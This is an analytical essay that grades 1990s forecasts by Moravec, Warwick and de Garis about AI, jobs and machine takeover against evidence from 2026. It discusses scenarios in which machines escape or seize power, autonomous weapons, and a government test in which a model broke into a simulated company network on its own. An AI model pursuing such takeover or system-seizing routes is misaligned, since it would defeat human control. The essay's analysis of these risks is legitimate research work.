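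In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. He argues that a sociologically realistic forecast has to include resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, and thinks the European Union may be better able to absorb job losses because it has stronger welfare systems and labour laws.

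Recent politics supports him. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure had partly decided the American midterm elections in November. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, a strike no longer threatens the employer, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from a riot. People therefore have the most power to make rules for an automated economy before it arrives. *Position* likewise recommends that governments pass its token tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

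### Labour's share of income

In its early stages, Moravec's scenario would look like a fall in labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to workers rather than owners. In the United States, that share has reached 52.8 percent, the lowest in records going back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A different measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

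Most of the fall in workers' share of income happened before AI could have caused it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the bureau's measure at 63.9 percent in early 2000. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it had mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So about 7 of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000, and perhaps more, had disappeared more than a decade before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists usually blame some combination of globalisation, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

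The drop in 2026 may have more to do with AI, but that doesn't mean AI has been replacing workers. Suppose workers get $54 of an economy's $100 income. If chipmakers and other companies then earn an extra $2 in profit from the AI boom, labour's share falls to 54 out of 102, or 52.9 percent, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Corporate profits rose 9 percent in the second quarter, according to Crosby, while unemployment remained relatively low.

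If the decline since 2000 continued at its average rate, labour's share of income would still be about 47 percent in 2040. The decline would have to be dramatically faster for people's work to hardly matter in the economy by then. That could happen if AI improves as fast as recent measurements suggest, but income statistics do not show an acceleration yet.

Output per hour worked should also rise quickly if companies are replacing many people with machines. In the United States, it has lately grown at close to its postwar average of about 2 percent a year, which suggests that the economy as a whole is not rapidly replacing workers. AI could still be raising productivity in some companies without visibly changing the total, since new technology often takes years to spread.

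### Jobs for beginners

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence in a November speech. IANS's *US* (2026) quotes him as saying that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, and that AI was making some workers more productive and creating new occupations. According to Reuters, he also saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers". Barr thought much would depend on competition between AI companies. If AI became cheap and widely available, small businesses could share in the gains, but if a few companies dominated, most of the gains would go to their owners.

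*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, provides the clearest evidence about young workers. It uses payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people used AI to do tasks for them, and was absent where they used it mainly to help them work.

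AI taking over beginners' tasks would produce this pattern, but the timing fits poorly because the AI models of 2023 were not good enough to replace many programmers, even junior ones. Interest rates had also just risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes affecting each employer as a whole, but an employer that is short of money often stops hiring beginners first. AI probably explains part of the decline, and a larger part as the models improved, but nobody has separated the causes convincingly.

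According to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges, the number of undergraduates in computer and information science fell in the autumn of 2025 after years of growth. Newspapers have linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. The drop is evidence only of what students expect, and they could be reacting to a few years of poor hiring, as students did after the dot-com crash in the early 2000s.

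### The order in which jobs went

Moravec told Platt that robots would make cleaning and deliveries cheaper soon after 2000. Around 2010, he said, they would move on to car repair, bathroom cleaning and factory assembly. In Platt's summary, companies would then automate "from the bottom up", starting with the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design, planning and finally management.

The order Moravec gave Platt was wrong for the stages he put dates on, and the actual order has been almost the reverse. By 2026 AI could do a large part of a programmer's work and some of a lawyer's or an accountant's, while robots still could not reliably clean an ordinary bathroom or repair a car.

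His 1993 essay was more accurate. He observed that computers were already replacing clerks, secretaries and managers. But he expected people to keep working in law, engineering and research until smarter computers replaced "the last telecommuters", at about the same time as robots replaced janitors, drivers and construction crews. Moravec's paradox should have made him more worried about the telecommuters, since their work is mostly reasoning and comes to them through a computer. He seems to have assumed that a program could not reason well about the world until it had learned common sense from robots.

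The order in which jobs disappear also affects Moravec's political prediction. He imagined a majority of former workers voting against a small class of owners. If professionals lose their jobs first, they will have more money and better connections than factory workers did, which may help them get a pension or other protection passed. But they could settle for protecting their own professions, and cleaners and mechanics who still had jobs might see little reason to help them.

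### Companies without people, and the pension

A-corps remain a proposal, and no large company is known to operate without human managers. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A later version with better tools did better. These results are already old by the standards of AI. The law is also an obstacle, since Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be human.

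Moravec placed fully automated companies and the world they would support around 2050, so his prediction of a universal pension is not yet due. Nothing like it exists today. Alaska comes closest to Albus's version. In 1976 the state created a fund to invest part of its oil income, and since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The dividend is useful but not enough to live on.

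Retirement ages, meanwhile, have been rising. A law passed in 1983 is raising the age for a full Social Security pension in the United States from 65 to 67. In 2025 Denmark's parliament voted to raise the country's retirement age to 70 by 2040, the year in which Moravec expected people to have no advantage over robots in any job.

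## Losing power through force or war

Votes and pensions do not protect people against an opponent that can take control by force. Warwick, de Garis and Moravec each described a future in which humanity loses control this way, although in de Garis's version people start the killing. Each scenario depends on earlier developments, some of which have begun.

### Warwick's labour camps

Warwick set a chapter of *In the Mind of the Machine* in 2050. In extracts Fehlinger (1999) copied to a mailing list, machines rule the world and keep many people as labourers, because people can follow simple orders and climb into awkward places. The machines castrate the labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. They start work at 12, work almost 16 hours a day and are usually worn out by 27 or 28, when the machines send them to an incinerator. The few wild humans live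 mostly underground to escape gas attacks.

These extracts describe the result but not how the machines won, which Warwick came closer to explaining in his 1997 newspaper article. He thought an intelligent network that could not affect the physical world could take over banking and trade but little else. In his view, the danger begins when a country connects such a network to missiles or pilotless aircraft and lets it respond to an attack automatically. The network might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had a similar one. People would not dare switch off their own network because that would leave them defenceless.

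This is a better argument than Warwick's comparison with farm animals because it doesn't depend on machines wanting to dominate anyone. Two rival countries might both be safer without such networks, but neither can safely give them up alone. The obvious solution is an agreement, and the publisher's description of Warwick's *March of the Machines* mentions an "urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty".

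### De Garis's war between people

The fullest account of the war over artilects comes from de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, a book draft. He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. Household machines talk a little better every year, and their owners start to wonder how clever the manufacturers will let them become.
2. Terrans, who oppose building artilects, sabotage companies and assassinate researchers.
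3. A machine does something terrible, such as poisoning its owners, and governments eventually ban machines above a certain intelligence.
4. Cosmists, who want artilects at any cost, go into hiding. Several hundred settle on an asteroid, pretending to be miners, and develop both artilects and weapons.
5. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony. The war that follows kills billions.

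De Garis placed the war in the second half of the century, probably late. He called the asteroid colony speculation but thought a major war almost certain, because neither side could accept a compromise. He expected Terrans to consider killing millions of Cosmists justified if it saved humanity, and the most fanatical Cosmists to value one artilect above trillions of people. When he asked lecture audiences to choose a side, they split roughly evenly, although he had expected only about 10 percent to be Cosmists. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are unlikely to be a representative sample, and de Garis thought most of the public would eventually side with the Terrans.

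He also thought Warwick's remedy, brain implants, would make matters worse, because Terrans couldn't tell enhanced people from ordinary ones and so would become more paranoid.

*Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* arrives at a death toll in the billions by extrapolating from about 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons could kill that many people, but the extrapolation is no reason to expect it, because no war since 1945 has come close to killing as many people as the Second World War did.

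### Moravec's abandoned machines

Moravec's scenario appears in the "2100 and beyond" section of his 1993 essay. High taxes on large, dangerous sites would push automated companies to do their research in space. A company would send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where the colony would use sunlight and local materials to build everything else. If the parent company on Earth then failed, its research division would carry on with nobody in charge. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

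A small seed would be enough because it could copy itself. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would weigh about 100 million tonnes after 20 years and would have used up the entire asteroid belt after 55. Moravec expected the machines to compete for material and sunlight during this growth. He thought they would rarely fight, since "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", but those that fell behind would become raw material for the rest. He wrote that people who stayed too long on Earth might routinely become raw material too.

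He suggested that the laws built into companies on Earth could require them to defend the planet. This plan is weak because he also expected machines in space to develop faster than those on Earth, so the defenders would fall further behind every year.

A mailing-list post by Finney (1997), *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compares Moravec's future with de Garis's. In both, the builders or their machines escape into space. Moravec thought the machines would leave Earth alone for a while, but de Garis thought the Terrans would go after them. Moravec did foresee one conflict among people. He wanted anyone who sought superhuman powers to leave Earth and give up their legal rights, and he feared "very ugly confrontations" with those who upgraded themselves in secret.

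### What would have to come first

| Scenario | Precondition | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick | Armed forces depend on AI | Partly present |
| Warwick | Weapons attack without a human decision | Present in limited forms |
| Warwick | Machines can seize systems that people have not given them | Shown in a simulation |
| De Garis | Organised camps for and against building artilects | Early signs |
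| De Garis | A worldwide ban drives the builders into hiding | Absent |
| Moravec | Companies run without people | Absent, apart from small experiments |
| Moravec | Factories in space copy themselves | Absent |

Moravec's preconditions are the furthest from being met. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), he observed that machines had already gone farther and seen more in space than people had, which is still true. But making things there is much harder than visiting. Spacecraft have brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material in total, and an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. No machine in space can build a copy of itself.

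### Who decided in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is the best test of Warwick's military preconditions. Their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir that combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports to find possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran and that the Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March.

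A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, so there may have been more time to check them. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

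On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.

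If Petraeus is right, a person could have stopped the strike but did not. That would show how dependence on machines can weaken human control even when no machine is making its own decisions or pursuing its own aims. Warwick told Salon that people would be "crazy and stupid" to let machines affect how the world operates. Governments have now gone a good way towards doing so, but they could still turn Maven off and go back to choosing targets more slowly. That would be much riskier against an enemy with an equally fast system, the case Warwick had in mind.

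Weapons that fire automatically are older than his prediction. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* groups it with Israel's Iron Dome and similar systems that have only seconds to respond, and notes that they are local, defensive and not aimed at people. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack on their own after jamming cuts the operator's signal. But a person chooses where to send them, and no country is known to have given a machine the authority to start a war.

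### Breaking into a simulated company

To take power by force, machines would probably need to control computers that nobody had given them. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute tested for this ability on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and not deliberately left a way in.

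Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model broke into a test network without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 78 percent. Earlier that year, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts recorded by the AI Security Institute.

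The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders can also use such models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

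The result makes it much more plausible that a capable model could gain access to systems without a person guiding it, which is one step in Warwick's scenario. It provides little evidence about the other steps. The institute chose the target, and breaking into a company's network falls far short of holding power over a country whose people can disconnect cables and cut off electricity. When models have entered real systems during tests that went wrong, they were pursuing tasks that people had set.

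### Terrans and Cosmists in 2026

De Garis was right that talking machines would make people uneasy, although the machines arrived as chatbots instead of household robots. Opposition to AI is now a political force. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states.

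Few of these voters are Terrans in de Garis's sense. Opponents of data centres mainly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a company could satisfy many of them by building somewhere else or paying for its own power. Other campaigners are much closer to Terrans. In 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Whether to build superintelligence is almost exactly the question de Garis expected to divide humanity, but these campaigners have used petitions and protests rather than weapons.

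Whether Cosmists exist depends on how strictly one applies de Garis's definition. He called anyone a Cosmist who favoured building artilects and accepted the risk that they would wipe out humanity. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, and all three companies kept building more capable models. But they say they want to reduce the risk and benefit people, whereas de Garis's Cosmists would accept human extinction for the sake of something greater. Moravec fits that description better than any of the three company heads, and he expected to persuade people by selling them useful robots.

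The war de Garis predicted would also require a ban severe enough to drive AI's builders off the planet. In 2026 those builders are among the world's most valuable companies and sell to governments, so they have no reason to work in secret on an asteroid.

### The missing treaty

On 21 November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules and that Russia argued existing law already covers such weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that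 Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final document.

Experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Jurist reports that 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests.

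Warwick's argument helps explain the deadlock, since the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose by giving them up. De Garis similarly thought Japan might refuse a ban on artilects if Korea or China ignored it and took over Japan's market.

A treaty on weapons would still leave companies free to build more intelligent machines. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover national defence. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Such a limit would be partly enforceable, because training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, much as making nuclear fuel takes large plants that inspectors can visit. But a finished model fits on a few disks, so its spread would be far harder to stop than that of uranium.

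### Borrowed from films and history

Comparisons with films make these scenarios easy to dismiss as science fiction. Salon introduced Warwick's ideas through *The Matrix*, and the American publisher of his book compared it to horror films in its advertising. De Garis mentioned the *Terminator* films and helped found a small Hollywood company to spread his warning. The scenarios also borrow heavily from human history. Warwick's camps resemble Stalin's, and de Garis modelled his two sides on capitalists and communists.

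A prediction that borrows a familiar story feels more likely than it is. Every added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. If de Garis's five steps each had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 17 percent chance of happening. He could fairly reply that the details were only an example and that many other routes lead to war, but he would then need a reason to think that most possible routes do. Human history is a better guide to de Garis's war, in which both sides are people, than to how machines would behave.

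None of this shows that the scenarios are wrong. Whether a weapon can fire without permission or a model can break into a network is a factual question, even if a film first raised it. Checking for such preconditions is therefore useful, but finding one doesn't mean the rest will follow. Armies would adopt faster targeting software in almost any future, including those in which machines never take over. Suppose someone gives Warwick's scenario a 1 percent chance, and thinks armies would be certain to become dependent on AI if it were coming true and 80 percent likely to otherwise. Seeing that dependence should raise their estimate only to about 1.2 percent. The hacking result deserves more weight, because far fewer people would have expected it by 2026.

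### Verdicts on force and war

| Prediction | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick: machines rule and keep people as labourers | 2050 | Not yet due |
| De Garis: intellectuals begin a vigorous debate about artilects | 2000 to 2010 | Held up, in small circles |
| De Garis: an artificial brain industry is on its feet | 2010 | Failed |
| De Garis: a war over artilects kills billions | 2050 to 2100 | Not yet due |
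| Moravec: abandoned machines evolve in space and return for Earth's resources | 2100 and beyond | Too vague to score |

Moravec's scenario has a starting date but no deadline, so it could never be proved wrong. Warwick's treaty was a recommendation, so it gets no verdict, though nobody has adopted it. His date for machine rule is clearer than most of his other dates. Marshall, who interviewed him for the magazine *Computing*, also reported his view that people could be at the mercy of computers by 2050.

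The labour camps are the least believable part of Warwick's scenario, because they require machines that can conquer humanity but still need people to climb over rough ground. Robots in 2026 are much worse at physical work than at reasoning, but machines able to run the world could presumably design better robots, and would then not need the labourers.

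## What the record says about today's forecasts

Most of the dates for machine takeover in the 1990s predictions are still ahead. Moravec expected robots to displace humanity some time after 2040, Warwick set his labour camps in 2050, and de Garis put his war in the second half of the century. The absence of a takeover by 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against them. Sceptics often cite that absence in answer to current warnings about AI, applying the sensible everyday rule that someone who keeps announcing disasters deserves less attention each time one fails to arrive.

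### The missing takeover

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose that in 1999 a reader gave a 20 percent chance to a machine takeover by 2100. Going by the authors' dates, the reader also thought that if a takeover was coming, there was a 5 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2026. In December 2026 the reader has seen none, which leaves two possibilities:

- A takeover is coming but has not happened yet: 20 percent × 95 percent = 19 percent.
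- No takeover is coming this century: 80 percent.

The reader's new estimate is 19 ÷ (19 + 80), or 19.2 percent, so 27 years without a takeover have lowered it by less than one percentage point. It would have fallen much further if the predictions had been for a takeover early in the century.

| Chance that a coming takeover would have happened by 2026 | Estimate after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 19.2 percent |
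| 25 percent | 15.8 percent |
| 70 percent | 7.0 percent |
| 95 percent | 1.2 percent |

The predictions whose dates have passed are a better reason for doubt. Moravec's universal robots, Warwick's robot cat and de Garis's billion neurons all failed to appear on time, and people who were wrong about the next ten years may well be wrong about the next fifty. If a reader thinks universal robots had a 60 percent chance of not appearing by 2020 if a takeover was coming, and an 80 percent chance if not, the reader's estimate of the chance of a takeover drops from 19 to 15 percent.

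But the reader also has to count evidence on the other side. Suppose AI had a 25 percent chance of solving famous mathematical problems by 2026 if a takeover was coming, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Seeing AI solve them would then raise the estimate from 15 to 31 percent. Someone who thinks mathematical ability has nothing to do with gaining power would leave it at 15. The two readers disagree about what current AI can lead to, and they can't settle that by counting the years since 1999.

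### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Takeover in these arguments depends on human-level AI, and predictions of human-level AI have a longer record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. About 36 percent fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

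The most quoted finding, that experts did no better than non-experts in the sense that their dates looked the same, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala took for "expert" actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Moravec therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

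When Armstrong regrouped the data, the groups did differ. Dates 10 to 25 years away made up 54 percent of the predictions from people working specifically on general AI, 47 percent of those from futurists and 27 percent of those from other AI researchers. The people most committed to building general AI were among the most optimistic.

The cluster of predictions around 20 years looks suspicious because a date that far off is close enough to make the work exciting, but few people will remember to check it. Still, "about 20 years" will be right at some point, and a forecast of 16 to 25 years made in 2012 pointed to 2028 to 2037, which now looks quite reasonable. Resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast with a 70-year horizon could not have failed by 2012, however poor it was. Most of the 1990s predictions fall outside this cluster anyway. Moravec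 usually predicted 40 years or more, and de Garis predicted 20 to 50.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between predicting "grind", steady work whose pace people can estimate, and predicting insight. A forecast based on computer speed treats AI as grind, which is justified only if the forecaster can show that no new ideas are needed. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't close. A proof came 14 years later, with the help of AI. This supports their claim that nobody can date an insight, and also shows that insights can come early.

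### Was there a chorus of failed prophets?

The failed-prophecy argument depends on the claim that experts have been predicting human-level AI continuously since the 1950s. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that hype peaked from 1956 to 1973 and that people exaggerate even that peak. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In another famous prediction, a 1970 *Life* magazine article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also misspelled the name of the robot it described and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

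A survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, gives a fairer picture of expert opinion. About 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong, but the third and largest may still prove right.

Researchers became more cautious afterwards. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. The collection Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Since few others were making such forecasts, he wasn't following a trend, and the later failures of other people's predictions can't be counted against him.

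Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have seen through the early optimism. He thought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report, had correctly identified what was wrong with the AI methods of the 1960s, and that AI researchers had hardly answered him. Dreyfus did this by examining the methods, well before there was a long record of missed predicted dates.

### Grading the futurists

Some people have tried to measure how often long-range predictions of any kind come true. This is difficult because forecasters often wrote too vaguely for anyone to judge whether they were right (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

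Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to avoid choosing people who were famous for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade non-fiction predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses, all of which the last column below counts as wrong.

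| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 percent | 40 percent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 percent | 28 percent |

Among predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Karnofsky concluded that long-range forecasting was far from hopeless, since these writers had put in little effort and still did reasonably well.

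Dan Luu, a software engineer, judged a different group much more harshly. He took his names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and graded each prediction exactly as written. Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu thought they had relied on one or two big ideas, especially exponential growth, and had seldom studied their own mistakes. Better predictors, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50 percent, knew their subjects in detail.

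### Why the graders disagree

The gap exists partly because Arb and Luu graded different people and partly because they used different rules. The robot vacuum cleaner Moravec predicted, for example, arrived eight years late. Luu's method would count that prediction as a miss. Karnofsky would probably exclude it as a near miss, and someone who wanted to know whether Moravec understood where the technology was going might call it a success.

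Even a single set of grades can produce very different scores. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Luu averaged the ratings and counted three predictions as true. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, tried several other methods on a cleaned version of the same ratings. It counted three predictions as true using a strict average, six using the middle rating, eight using a looser average and fourteen using the most common rating, a range of 3 to 13 percent. Kurzweil scored poorly under every method, and even in Karnofsky's more generous summary, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

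Vague wording also makes predictions hard to grade. Luu refused to grade statements that something "may well" happen, some of which Arb had marked as correct. A commenter on the reply complained that Luu criticised futurists for sounding too certain and then threw out the predictions in which they sounded uncertain. Stating a probability would solve this, but almost none of the earlier futurists did so. Readers also disputed individual grades. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay, objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, although the first person reached space twelve years later.

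A forecaster's record also depends on how difficult the predictions were. Luu noted that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that the economy would not collapse. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Someone who bets every year that machines will not take over will also have a perfect record until the year they do, so such a record is little evidence of the size of the risk.

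Moravec fits Luu's rule badly. He knew robots as well as anyone, but his dates for them were wrong. His forecast of computer prices did well, although it was the kind of exponential extrapolation that Luu distrusts. De Garis was even closer to his subject, yet he missed the deadline for a machine he was building himself. This may be because he was estimating his own project. Armstrong and Sotala mention research suggesting that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, unless it is their own.

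### Who gets remembered

A reader in 2026 is more likely to have heard of Moravec than of de Garis, mainly because some of what Moravec wrote now looks right. Remembering mostly the successful predictions makes the forecasters of the 1990s look wiser than they were. If fifty writers each predict a different year between 2000 and 2050 for an invention, one of them will be exactly right by luck, and that writer will get the most attention from journalists.

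People also quote selectively from one person's work. Admirers quote Moravec's 1988 forecast of computer prices and rarely mention his failed one from 1978. Warwick's critics can do the opposite by quoting his publisher's ten-year deadline.

Moravec's success was more than luck, though. He explained how he had reached his number and published the data behind the curve, so readers at the time could have checked parts of his argument. Also, few people were publishing dates in the 1970s and 1980s, so his forecast was not simply the one that happened to be right among many. This second reason is weaker, because the collection's compilers worked for an institute close to the futurists and may have missed forecasts published elsewhere.

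Gwern asks what a reader in 1988 should have looked for to justify believing Moravec over nearly all of the field's leading figures. His list of questions, as revised by an AI model, also includes whether Moravec would be "a failed forecaster or a successful theorist" if machines succeed humanity 20 years later than he said. The theory matters more than the date for deciding whether to worry, but the date matters a great deal for deciding what to do this decade.

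The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes learning from a similar mistake. He had thought that people who devoted their careers to AI risk in the 2010s were making a bad bet, but many of them now hold influential positions in a very important industry. They were right that AI would matter, which gives them some credibility on the danger too, but nobody has yet been able to check what they said about takeover.

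### How the ideas travelled

Many prominent people now take the possibility of machine takeover seriously. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently, but much of it traces back to the same few books and mailing lists.

The Extropians were a group of Californian technological optimists who started a magazine in 1988 and an email list in 1991. They read *Mind Children* closely, and in 1994 they printed Moravec's *The Age of Robots* in the proceedings of their first conference. Subscribers to the list passed around de Garis's articles as well. Several people who later shaped the debate on AI risk took part:

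- Robin Hanson wrote for the magazine and organised the 1998 discussion of Moravec's paper on brains and hardware. He later wrote a book about an economy of copied human minds, an idea that *Mind Children* had made popular.
- Nick Bostrom co-founded the transhumanist association whose journal published Moravec's paper. He used Moravec's brain estimate as the lower bound of his own, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider audience.
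- Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager, after reading Vinge, who had relied on Moravec for the growth of computing power. He went on to co-found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and to start LessWrong.

Kurzweil was less involved in the list but drew on Moravec's books, and he used the retina estimate in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

These connections continue today. Paul Christiano, one of the most influential forecasters, helped start AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, and METR began as a team inside his Alignment Research Center. Even the studies of past predictions come largely from this circle. MIRI collected the data that Armstrong and Sotala used. Sotala worked at MIRI, Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Muehlhauser ran MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy. Their findings were often unflattering to their own side, which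 is reassuring, but an outsider might have looked in other places.

Muehlhauser found that 18 of the 65 individual forecasts he classified came from this tight-knit group of 1990s futurists. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such overlap costs. If *n* forecasters' errors all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is worth only as much as this number of independent forecasts:

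*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the forecasts of 18 people have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about as much as 1.9 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 4.1. No one has measured the real correlation, but 18 forecasters who have read the same books should persuade a reader much less than 18 who formed their views independently.

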